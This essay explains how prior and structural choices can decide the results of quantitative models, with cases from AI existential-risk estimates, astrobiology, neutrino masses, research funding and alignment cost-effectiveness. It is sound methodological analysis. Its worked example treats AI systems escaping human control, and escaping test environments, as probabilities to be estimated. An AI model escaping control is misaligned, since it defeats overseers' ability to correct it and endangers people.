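# How modelling choices can settle conclusions about AI risk before evidence is used

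## When has a modelling choice settled the answer?

A quantitative risk model turns judgements about the parts of a possible disaster into a number for the whole. The nuclear, aviation and banking industries have long used such models, and researchers now build them for artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, how soon very capable systems will arrive, or how much money should go to safety work. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

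A model depends on choices as well as data. When data are plentiful, a poor choice tends to show up because the model's output doesn't match what people observe. But many inputs to AI risk models have little or no data behind them, so the choice of a distribution's shape or an equation's form can determine the answer before any evidence is used.

### The parts of a model

Suppose a modeller wants to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The modeller assigns an 80% chance that developers build a system able to overpower human institutions, a 10% chance that such a system escapes control, and a 25% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2%.

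Each of the three inputs is a parameter. The outcome variable is the quantity the model reports, here the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and it is also a choice. People who quote a "P(doom)", their personal probability of an AI disaster, do not all mean the same disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the meanings in use.

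A single number hides uncertainty, so modellers often give each parameter a probability distribution instead. The distribution they choose before using the evidence in question is called the prior, and combining it with the evidence gives the posterior. To carry the uncertainty through to the output, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. If the 80% can be anything from 60% to 100%, the 10% anything from 0 to 20%, and the 25% anything from 0 to 50%, with all values in a range equally likely, the average result is still 2%, half the runs fall below about 1.5%, and a few come close to 10%. This spread comes entirely from the ranges the modeller chose, though it can look like a measurement.

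Multiplying the three numbers is itself a structural assumption, a choice about the model's form. It commits the modeller to a single route on which all three steps must happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilisation could fail, splits the total differently. If C is a specified catastrophe and E an existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

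The last term covers outcomes without such a catastrophe, which may include a gradual and permanent loss of human power. A modeller may drop this term only by openly assuming that its probability is zero. If the modeller in the example gave these outcomes a 3% chance, the total would rise from 2% to 5%. The modeller could not have found the missing 3 percentage points by refining the first three parameters.

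Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the right values in a model, while structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's form. Other fields have struggled to account for structural uncertainty. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000) adds a third source, the randomness within a given model, and observes that actuaries commonly treat only this one rigorously. According to *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure* (2006), environmental modellers often acknowledge structure as the main source of uncertainty in their predictions, but their formal analyses have traditionally varied only the parameters and input data of one model. Varying the structure takes more work. For the groundwater study in *Model uncertainty*, researchers built three separate models from three interpretations of the same geology. A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't compare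 structures in this way, because all its runs use the same one.

### One ceiling, two answers

The distribution chosen for a parameter can also determine a result, even when everyone agrees on the parameter's highest possible value. Suppose all we know about a risk is that it is no greater than 2%. One modeller uses a uniform distribution from 0 to 2%, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal width. Another uses a log-uniform distribution from 0.0001% to 2% because they are unsure even of the order of magnitude, which is the usual reason for that choice. This distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose upper and lower ends have the same ratio, so the risk is as likely to be between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.01% and 0.1%.

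| | Uniform, 0 to 2% | Log-uniform, 0.0001% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | about 0.2% |
| Median | 1% | about 0.014% |
| Chance that the risk exceeds 0.5% | 75% | about 14% |

For a log-uniform distribution with ends a and b, the mean is (b − a) / ln(b/a), here 0.02 / 9.9, or about 0.002 (0.2%). The median is the square root of a × b, about 0.00014. A funder who pays for protection whenever the mean risk exceeds 0.5% would pay on the first modeller's figures and refuse on the second's, although both modellers have the same evidence.

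The uniform version is not neutral, because it puts 95% of its probability above 0.1% when nobody has measured the risk. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) makes the same objection to a published result by Lineweaver and Davis. They concluded with 95% confidence that life has a better than 13% chance of arising on an Earth-like planet, but the figure depended on a uniform prior for that chance. The paper calls such a prior "quite informative" because it all but ignores extreme values. The log-uniform version is no more neutral, since it puts half its probability below 0.014%.

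The choice of summary statistic also matters. In the log-uniform case, about 90% of the mean comes from values above 0.2%, which have less than a quarter of the probability. This is why Bates warns, in the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The essay's headline estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%.

### Two working criteria

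A modelling choice has settled a conclusion if either of these holds:

1. The conclusion would have followed from almost any data that the author could have seen.
2. The conclusion reverses under another choice that the same data support equally well.

The first criterion is close to what Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, calls the severity requirement, which says that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. Many Bayesian statisticians reject severity as a measure of evidence because they think only the data actually observed matter, not the data that might have been observed. They can still use the criterion in another form, by comparing the posterior with the prior to see whether the data made any difference.

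A case from astrobiology meets both criteria. Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet cooled, and many people have read this as a sign that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. The unknown in their model was how often life would arise, per billion years, under the conditions of the young Earth. They took into account that intelligent creatures take billions of years to evolve, so nobody could be asking the question on a planet of Earth's age where life had begun late. With that allowance, the early start is weak evidence. It favours a high rate over a tiny one by a factor of about 15 on optimistic dates, and by a negligible factor of about 1.1 on conservative dates.

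They then tried three priors with the same ceiling of 1,000 events per billion years. Before any fossil evidence is used, a prior uniform in the rate puts 99.9% of its probability above one event per billion years, while a prior uniform in the waiting time (one divided by the rate) puts 99.9% below. In both cases the posterior almost exactly matched the prior, so the same observation implied that life is probably common under the first prior and probably rare under the second. The observation made a large difference only under the log-uniform prior, where the probability of a rate below one event per billion years fell from 50% to about 12%. On the first criterion, the prior uniform in the rate would have given the conclusion "life starts easily" even on the conservative dates, from data with almost no information.

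*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) found that results from this family of priors also depend strongly on the arbitrary limits set for the range. Its own approach also treats the time that intelligence needs as unknown. It favours the view that life is common by a factor somewhat above 3, for worlds that stay like the early Earth for a billion years or more.

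The second criterion works only if the conclusion is stated precisely first, as a dispute in physics illustrates. Neutrinos have three masses, and physicists want to know whether their order is "normal", with one mass well above the other two, or "inverted", with two nearly equal masses above a lighter one. In 2017 Simpson, Jimenez and two co-authors reported odds of 42 to 1 for the normal order and called this strong evidence. Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017) replied in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"* that nearly all of that strength came from the prior. A log-uniform prior on each mass makes near-equal masses unlikely, and the inverted order needs two of them. Analyses that started from even odds and added the cosmological data arrived at only 2 to 1 or 3 to 1 for the normal order. The claim that the data are strong evidence for the normal order therefore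 depends on the prior, although the data still lean that way when the prior is changed.

Modelling choices can also reverse results in ordinary research, without anyone acting in bad faith. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* reports on an exercise that varied equally defensible modelling choices on several well-studied topics. Across these variations, the same variable often had many statistically significant positive effects and many significant negative ones.

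The phrase "equally well" raises a difficulty, because a determined critic can always invent some choice that overturns a result. Mayo cites the statistician Barnard's remark that every hypothesis has a rival which says that things had to turn out as they did. That rival fits the data perfectly, so a good fit isn't enough to make an alternative count. The alternative also needs a justification that a modeller could have given before seeing the output, and people will disagree about some of these justifications. Modellers can use formal tests to count how many alternatives overturn a result, but someone still has to decide which alternatives to include.

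### False inputs, honest doubt and valid deduction

Settling the answer through a modelling choice is different from making an error. If the modeller in the three-step example had entered 80% where the source had 8%, they could correct it by checking the source. In the 0 to 2% example, neither modeller has an error to correct, because both respected everything known about the risk. Their means still differ by a factor of five and their medians by a factor of about seventy.

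When data are uninformative, wide distributions are the proper output, as *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* points out. Someone who reports that a risk lies between 0.0001% and 2%, and that nothing known narrows the range, has not let a prior settle the answer. The prior settles it when that person reduces the range to a single figure, such as 1% or 0.2%, and a reader takes that figure for a finding.

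Valid deduction can look similar because it doesn't depend on data either. The formula for P(E) above holds whatever numbers go into it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that its identities supply no numerical estimate. "If the risk is uniform between 0 and 2%, its mean is 1%" is also valid. Schwetz and colleagues restated the neutrino result in this form, saying that if the masses are assumed to have very different sizes, the normal order is more likely. They did not dispute that statement, but they objected to presenting it as something the data had established, which is what happens whenever a conclusion is stated without its premise.

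### Why evidence seldom corrects AI risk estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probability of extinction from AI, and no physical theory from which to derive it. They contrast this with asteroid risk. Astronomers have never observed an impact that ended a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. The paper also points to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the organisers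 reported that few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on such numbers, which they suspect are too high. The lack of data alone does not support that suspicion, because it makes an estimate of 0.38% as hard to correct as one of 12%. Touzet and colleagues accept that historical data are missing but still want quantified models. They argue that numbers let people compare scenarios and see which step most needs a safeguard, and that a prior based on expert judgement can be updated as test results and incident reports come in. They add that the methods are only as valid as their assumptions.

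Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have a related weakness. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It had not arrived when they wrote, so nobody could score forecasters on predicting it. They found that highly uncertain parameters dominate the output of the influential models that project its arrival from computing power, and that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested those models. Among the inputs, growth in computing power has years of measurements behind it, but the computation needed to match a human brain is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

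A conclusion that a prior has settled may still be true, as the neutrino dispute now illustrates. In *From Evidence to Evident*, Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), who also wrote the disputed 2017 paper, returned to the question with a much more precise measurement. The new data cap the sum of the three neutrino masses at 0.0642 electronvolts with 95% confidence. The normal order requires a sum of at least 0.059, and the inverted order at least 0.099. Under the standard cosmological model, four different priors now all give decisive support to the normal order, and even the conservative one gives a factor above 460. The choice of prior still changes the strength of the evidence about tenfold, but it no longer changes the conclusion.

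Physicists waited nine years for that measurement. AI researchers can gather data on intermediate steps, such as how often systems escape a test environment, and use it to make the 10% estimate in the three-step example more precise. No comparable measurement is expected for the 25% estimate of what follows an escape.

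## What does a log-uniform prior assume?

Modellers use log-uniform priors for many quantities whose order of magnitude they don't know, such as inputs to models of AI progress or the cost of solving an unsolved problem. They have no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another, so they give each the same probability. The form of the prior also shouldn't depend on the currency, since someone who is ignorant of a cost in dollars is equally ignorant of it in yen. A log-uniform prior meets this condition because it gives equal probability to ranges with equal ratios, and converting the currency doesn't change those ratios.

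### The density and its end points

On a range from a to b, the log-uniform density is

f(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)).

The range from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as wide as the range from 10 to 100, but the density there is a tenth as high, so the two ranges have the same probability. If the prior runs from a to b, integrating its density from c to d gives a probability of ln(d/c) / ln(b/a), which is the share of the whole range, on a logarithmic scale, that lies between c and d.

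The term ln(b/a) makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it grows without limit as a approaches zero or b grows without limit, so the probability of any fixed interval approaches zero. A log-uniform distribution "from 0 to 2%" therefore doesn't exist. The modeller has to choose a floor above zero, often with no evidence about where it should be. In the earlier example of a risk capped at 2%, a floor of 0.0001% gave a 14% chance that the risk exceeds 0.5%, and a mean of 0.2%. A floor a million times lower reduces that chance to about 6% and the mean to 0.08%.

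Cosmologists face the same difficulty when their data put an upper limit on a quantity but no lower limit. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses mν* (Hergt, Handley and colleagues, 2021) reviews how choosing a uniform or a logarithmic prior affects model comparisons in two such cases.

### Ignorance about x and about log x

Someone who knows nothing about x also knows nothing about log x, but no distribution is uniform in both. If x is uniform between 1 and 1,000, about 90% of the probability lies above 100. If log x is uniform over the same range, a third does. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't determine a distribution, and the modeller has to choose which version of the quantity to treat as uniform. This problem doesn't arise in the usual teaching example of Bayesian reasoning, a positive mammogram. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* observes that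 both the prior and the size of the update are known numbers in that example.

The log-uniform prior removes some of these conflicts, including the one Spiegel and Turner found between rates and waiting times. If a rate is log-uniform, so are its reciprocal and its square.

A log-uniform prior on a probability can give conflicting results depending on whether the modeller applies it to an event or to the event not happening. Suppose one modeller takes the chance of an existential catastrophe as log-uniform between 0.0001% and 100%. The median is 0.1%. A second modeller takes the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe as log-uniform over the same range. The median chance of avoiding it is then 0.1%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 99.9%. Both modellers have treated every order of magnitude alike. To prefer the first prior, a modeller needs some reason to think that catastrophe, rather than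 survival, is the outcome that might be extremely unlikely.

### From unknown difficulty to logarithmic returns

The log-uniform prior has strongly influenced how some funders think about research, mainly through one argument. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) collects a series of essays on how much to spend on problems such as fusion power, where nobody knows how much work a solution will take. The basic model has five steps.

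1. Every problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely.
2. Nobody knows D, even roughly. As a rule of thumb for "roughly", Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, from X to 10X, should hold more than 30% of the probability.
3. On a logarithmic scale, such beliefs should form a smooth and wide curve, probably with a single peak. A curve like that is nearly flat over short stretches, so a flat box can stand in for it. The box runs from x, the smallest amount that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the largest. A flat box on a logarithmic scale is a log-uniform distribution.
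4. Spending z solves the problem if D is no greater than z. The probability of this is the share of the box to the left of z, which is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).
5. If a solution is worth B, the expected benefit of spending z is B × ln(z/x) / ln(y/x). Each doubling of z adds B × ln 2 / ln(y/x), however much the funder has already spent.

Expected benefits therefore grow with the logarithm of resources. The algebra is correct, but the logarithm in step 5 comes from the log-uniform distribution assumed in step 3, which step 4 rewrites in cumulative form. A modeller who assumed a uniform distribution in step 3 would have derived, just as validly, that expected benefits grow in proportion to resources. The derivation uses no data on research budgets, discoveries or success rates, so its result restates the prior and is not a finding about research.

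Cotton-Barratt presents the model as a starting point for people who know very little, warns against using it blindly, and lists cases where it fails. For example, if a slow but certain method exists that requires 100,000 units of resources, the probability concentrates around that amount and a log-uniform prior fits poorly. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), a forum post that builds on the result, calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives a case where people knew too much to use it. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million plainly gave no real chance of making one and distributing it to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

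Step 1, a structural assumption, also matters. If the threshold is fixed, a failed attempt shows only that D is larger than the amount spent. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) instead models difficulty as the rate at which effort on a good approach produces success. Failure may then mean that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad, and the best strategy alternates between trying new ideas and returning to abandoned ones. In this model, total spending is not enough to describe progress.

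### A problem that costs between $1 billion and $1 trillion

Suppose a problem will cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion to solve, and the cost has a log-uniform prior. The range covers about ten doublings, and each has a 10% chance of containing the true cost (ln 2 / ln 1,000).

Now suppose funders have spent $10 billion without success. The part of the distribution below $10 billion is ruled out, and the rest scales up so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The chance that the next doubling of spending succeeds is ln 2 / ln(y/z), where z is the amount already spent and y is still the ceiling. This is ln 2 / ln 100, or 15%. The floor no longer affects the result, but raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion lowers the chance to 6%. The $10 billion of failed work provides almost no evidence about which ceiling is right, because it is far below both.

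The prior's shape matters at least as much. The table gives the chance that the next doubling of total spending solves the problem under four priors. The uniform and log-uniform priors run from $1 billion to $1 trillion. The log-normal has 90% of its probability in that range. The Pareto distribution, whose density falls as a power of cost, starts at $1 billion and has no upper limit. All but the uniform have the same median cost, about $32 billion.

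| Spent so far without success | Uniform | Log-uniform | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 13% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| $100 billion | 11% | 30% | 35% | 13% |
| $500 billion | 100% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

The three priors with the same median nearly agree at $10 billion. They differ by $500 billion because the log-uniform prior makes success certain before spending reaches the ceiling. Few people would believe that after seeing $500 billion spent without success.

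The log-normal avoids this sudden drop to zero. It also looks more like the single-peaked curve of step 3 than the log-uniform does, and it arises naturally when a cost is the product of many independent factors. But the modeller still has to choose end points for the 90% range that sets its width.

The argument for the Pareto distribution assumes more extreme ignorance than the log-uniform prior does. If nothing is known about the scale of D, the prior should have the same form at every scale, and only power laws do. Cutting off the part that past failures have ruled out leaves a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The chance that one more unit of spending succeeds is then α/z, where α sets how thick the tail is. In the log-uniform model that chance is 1/(z ln(y/z)), which depends on the ceiling y instead of α. Cotton-Barratt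 finds a ceiling easier to think about and doubts that anyone could work out α from first principles, though a broad class of solved problems might give an estimate. In the table α is 0.2, which leaves a 25% chance that the problem costs more than $1 trillion and makes its average cost infinite. The Pareto model also implies that every problem can eventually be solved and that there is a real chance of success at any moment, even when experts can see that no solution is close.

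Cotton-Barratt argues that errors in the ceiling do little harm because the formula takes its logarithm. A worked example on fusion assumes annual spending of $5 billion, a solution worth $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then yields a benefit of $22. Moving the 50% point to ten-thousandfold growth only halves the benefit, to $11, so the example still supports spending more on fusion.

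However, that robustness comes from the prior. With a uniform prior over the same ranges, the model gives about $5 per dollar for the hundredfold range and about 9 cents for the ten-thousandfold range, which reverses the conclusion. Cotton-Barratt could fairly reject the uniform prior because it puts about 45% of the probability in a single tenfold range, which breaks the 30% rule in step 2. A critic using it would have to say what they know about fusion that justifies so much confidence in the order of magnitude.

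### Do whole fields show logarithmic returns?

Cotton-Barratt also claims that the output of an entire field, such as a science or an industry, tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources it receives. Unlike the result for a single problem, this claim is about what happens in the world, so data could disprove it.

The theoretical argument for logarithmic returns comes from an essay by Cotton-Barratt, which considers a field with many separate problems. The argument assumes that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in total spending pays for roughly the same number of solutions. The log-uniform distribution here describes the difficulty of real problems rather than one person's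 beliefs.

Cotton-Barratt tested the approximation of logarithmic returns with a spreadsheet of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, which researchers work on in parallel. If returns were logarithmic, an extra unit of resources would be worth half as much after 2,000 units of spending as after 1,000. In the spreadsheet, its value fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, much closer to 2. These runs show how fast the approximation degrades near the end of a field, but not whether real problems are spaced this way, because the 5% steps were assumed.

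For evidence from real fields, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, of the series, draws on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. The first two support diminishing returns more clearly than they support a logarithm:

- **Drug approvals.** According to Scannell, in work published by the OECD, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns predict this fall if cumulative spending rose a hundredfold. But if output grew with the fifth root of spending, a rise of about three hundredfold would produce the same fall, so the trend alone cannot tell the two curves apart. After 2010 approvals per dollar rose slightly, which neither curve allows. Each new drug also had fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals may overstate the recovery in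 benefits.
- **Experience curves.** These describe how the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That is a logarithmic return only if the analyst counts progress in percentage reductions. Counted in dollars saved per unit, each doubling brings less than the one before.

An independent test gives more direct, though limited, support. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) checked it against publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data confirmed the principle except in the early phases of the disciplines, where output seemed to follow the square root of investment. Under a square-root law, each doubling of investment adds about 1.4 times as much output as the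 previous doubling, whereas under a logarithmic law each doubling adds the same amount. The relation between manpower and first-rate contributors also fluctuated strongly, and when Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or rising.

So the logarithm is a fair first guess for a mature field but a doubtful one for a young field, and how well it fits depends on which output the analyst counts. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy has nonetheless written that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default", citing Cotton-Barratt's model. A tenfold increase in spending cuts the value of the next dollar by 90% under the logarithm, but by about 58% under the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy had used for the charity evaluator GiveWell.

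In one estimate of the value of medical research, changing the assumed returns curve halves the cost of a given benefit. Cotton-Barratt's model in Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) gives a cost of about $8,500 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health), with a 90% range of $2,000 to $36,000. Research spending grows by 3% a year in the model, so under logarithmic returns the benefit of extra research today fades by 3% a year and adds up to 33 times the first year's benefit. Under Wagner-Döbler's square-root law, it would fade by only 1.5% a year and add up to 67 times the first year's benefit, which lowers the cost to about $4,300. Giving What We Can's conclusion that rich countries should spend more on medical research holds under either curve, since Britain's health service typically pays up to about $50,000 for the same benefit. The choice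 of curve changes the estimate less than the uncertainty in the other inputs does, but the 90% range doesn't account for it.

### What changes, and what doesn't, in the Fermi question

The universe has an enormous number of planets, yet astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom have argued that, given this silence, finding life elsewhere would be bad news for humanity. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested the argument under several priors. Their model has three unknown probabilities:

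- r, the chance that a suitable planet develops primitive life;
- s, the chance that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours;
- q, the chance that such a civilisation goes on to become visible across the universe.

There are perhaps 10²² suitable planets and we see no other civilisations, so the product r × s × q must be extremely small. Finding primitive life would suggest that r isn't small, in which case s or q must be. A small q would mean poor prospects for humanity.

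Verendel and Häggström first gave each of the three probabilities an independent uniform prior between 0 and 1. They then objected that this prior gives a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰ to r being below 10⁻⁵⁰, even though r could be that small if life requires the chance assembly of one long, specific molecule. Häggström had argued in earlier work that a uniform distribution does not guarantee objectivity. In the paper, they call it "just a model assumption among many other possibilities" and describe its unreflective use as bad practice.

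Their second prior was log-uniform. Its density, 1/x, has an infinite integral down to zero, so they had to cut it off, and they chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ "somewhat arbitrarily". Compared with the first prior, this raised the probability that r is below 10⁻⁵⁰ from almost nothing to one half, and lowered the expected value of q before any observation from 0.5 to about 0.004. Under both priors, finding primitive life still lowers the expected value of q, and finding a human-level civilisation lowers it further.

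The third prior did reverse the result. Verendel and Häggström kept the log-uniform shape but made r, s and q equal, on the idea that a universe might be generally favourable or generally unfavourable to complexity. Finding life then suggests a favourable universe, which raises the expected value of q, so it is good news. They consider this prior too extreme to be a very good choice, because it rules out every case in which the three probabilities differ. In an appendix, they show that the result still reverses when they mix in a small share of the uniform prior, which makes every combination of values possible again.

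The bad-news argument therefore holds when the shape of the priors changes, but not when the way they depend on one another changes. An analyst who had only replaced uniform distributions with log-uniform ones would have got a result in the same direction both times and might have called it robust. Verendel and Häggström regard all such conclusions as highly tentative, because the prior has no independent support and there is too little data to outweigh it. They say it would help to find out whether conditions that favour simple life also favour the later steps.

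## How do bounded ratios fix a comparison?

A funder choosing between two problems needs to know only how their costs compare. Suppose the first problem costs C to solve and the second costs C/k, so the second is k times cheaper. If each dollar earns credit for the share of the cost it covers, a dollar buys 1/C of the first solution and k/C of the second. Dividing the second figure by the first cancels C and leaves k, so the comparison is the same whether C is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

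The algebra is sound, and it allows comparisons where separate estimates would be hopeless. But k is the ratio of two unknown costs, and the modeller has to decide how large it could be. If the two costs were independent and each log-uniform between $1 billion and $1 trillion, k could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, and it would fall between 3 and 30 only about 22% of the time. A modeller who treats k as a bounded ratio between 3 and 30 therefore claims to know a good deal about how the two costs are related. If the final answer is a product of such ratios, their bounds also limit the answer.

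### Two kinds of alignment work

*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) compares two ways of spending money on aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI). General alignment work tries to get an ASI to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. "Alignment-to-animals" tries to make an aligned ASI good for animals. This second kind of work matters only if researchers solve general alignment and the resulting ASI would otherwise be bad for animals.

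Dickens spreads the cost of solving alignment from $1 billion to $1 trillion and notes that it doesn't affect the output. Four inputs remain in the comparison of progress per dollar:

- **Cost ratio.** Alignment-to-animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve than general alignment (90% range).
- **Field-building multiplier.** Early work on alignment-to-animals attracts more people and money, which multiplies its effect by 1 to 10 (90% range). General alignment gets no multiplier because it is already well known.
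- **Chance that researchers solve alignment.** This is 12%.
- **Chance that aligned ASI is bad for animals by default.** This is 30%.

The post gives the two ranges without naming the shape of their distributions. Dickens built the model in Squiggle, a language for writing estimates, in which "3 to 30" produces a log-normal distribution with 90% of its probability in that range. The median is the square root of 3 × 30, or 9.5. The mean is higher because of the long upper tail. It equals the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is ln(30/3)/3.29, or 0.70, which gives 12.1. The multiplier has the same σ, a median of 3.2 and a mean of 4.0. The headline is then

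12.1 × 4.0 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.8.

Dickens reports that alignment-to-animals is 1.7 times as cost-effective, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. The reconstruction gives 0.21 to 5.5, and Dickens mentions that the simulated figures change slightly from run to run.

A second comparison measures the benefit to animals per dollar. If a good outcome for animals is worth 1 and a bad one −b, solving general alignment is worth 0.7 − 0.3b on average, and turning a bad outcome into a good one is worth 1 + b. Dickens puts b between 0.01 and 0.1, with a mean of about 0.04. This raises the ratio to 2.7, the figure in the post. Fixing the field-building multiplier at 1 reverses the result, making general alignment 1.5 times as cost-effective for animals. The reconstruction also reproduces that figure.

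Dickens says that the cost ratio and the multiplier are intuitions, and that b is the input that could change the result most. A future that spread wild animal suffering across the universe might justify setting b to 100 or more. In the formula above, general alignment work harms animals on average once b exceeds about 2.3. The effects of the two kinds of work then have opposite signs, so their ratio doesn't measure how many times better one is than the other.

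### Where the close call comes from

The two probabilities multiply to 0.036, so alignment-to-animals is the better buy only if the cost ratio times the multiplier exceeds 28. The medians of the guessed ranges multiply to 30, and the model therefore gives alignment-to-animals a 53% chance of being the better buy. Dickens treats this closeness as informative because the model could have clearly favoured one option, and concludes that the choice is "a genuine close call" unless the model is biased. But the ranges came from intuition, and of the other ranges that nobody could rule out, some clearly favour alignment-to-animals and some clearly favour the alternative.

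| Change to the model | Alignment-to-animals relative to general alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Cost ratio of 1 to 10 | 0.6 |
| Cost ratio of 10 to 100 | 5.9 |
| Cost ratio of 1 to 90 | 3.5 |
| Multiplier fixed at 1 | 0.4 |
| 20% chance of solving alignment, 42.5% chance that it is bad for animals | 4.2 |

The range from 1 to 90 has the same median as the range from 3 to 30, so using the wider range adds only uncertainty. This still doubles the headline figure, because the mean of a log-normal distribution grows with its width for a given median. The shape of the distribution matters less here than the end points. Log-uniform distributions on the original ranges would give a headline figure of 1.65.

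The last row comes from an earlier essay, *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (Dickens, 2026), which derives the 70% chance of a good default for animals from two kinds of future. In the first, which has a 15% probability, current alignment techniques work, and the outcome has a 50% chance of being good for animals. In the second, which has a 30% probability, humanity gets more time and can find a deeper solution, which has an 80% chance of being good for animals. The average of the two chances, weighted by the probability of each future, is 70%.

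That average assumes researchers are equally likely to solve alignment in both kinds of future. But alignment is solved if current techniques work, and the probability of that alone is 15%, which is higher than the model's 12%. Dickens says 20% would be closer to intuition. If so, three quarters of the futures with aligned ASI are of the first kind, and the chance of a bad default for animals rises from 30% to 42.5%. The model treats these inputs as independent, which Dickens lists among its limitations.

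The cost of alignment doesn't cancel completely either. The 12% comes from a subsidiary model, as the probability that total investment exceeds the cost. Dickens gives the cost a 25% chance of being below $32 billion. A log-uniform prior would make that 50%, which would raise the 12% to 24% and double the headline figure, provided that investment stays below $32 billion.

The result also depends on which of the two costs the modeller estimates first. Dickens starts from the cost of general alignment and divides it by the cost ratio, k. If a modeller instead started from the cost of alignment-to-animals and multiplied it by k, the expected benefits per dollar would differ by a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.8, because the average of 1/k is not 1 divided by the average of k.

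A larger difficulty is that the 12% assumes an all-or-nothing threshold, whereas the headline gives every dollar proportional credit. Dickens explains that what matters is the chance that extra money gets an unsolved problem solved, but that modelling this directly "made the math weird". If the threshold applied throughout, money spent on general alignment would achieve nothing in the 88% of cases where nobody solves it. The 12% would then apply to both sides and cancel, and the model would instead need q, the chance that alignment-to-animals reaches its own, lower threshold. The ratio would be 14.7 × q, so alignment-to-animals would come out ahead if q were above about 7%. The model has no estimate of q, and Dickens puts spending on the problem so far at roughly zero.

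finm (2024) argues in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that when a problem pays off only once it is solved, the more uncertain we are about the effort required, the less likely our own contribution is to make the difference. Dividing one project's value by another's removes this uncertainty from the comparison, but the uncertainty still affects whether either project is worth funding.

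### Does tractability vary only a hundredfold?

Funders also multiply ratios when they compare whole causes. A common framework uses three factors: scale, the value of solving the problem; neglectedness, the percentage that an extra dollar adds to the resources already devoted to it; and tractability. EA Forum's *Tractability* defines the last as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve the problem, and refers readers to a 2022 post by Thomas Kwa. Kwa argues that tractability spans only two or three orders of magnitude in practice, far less than the other two factors. The argument for two runs as follows:

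1. Take as a baseline a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double.
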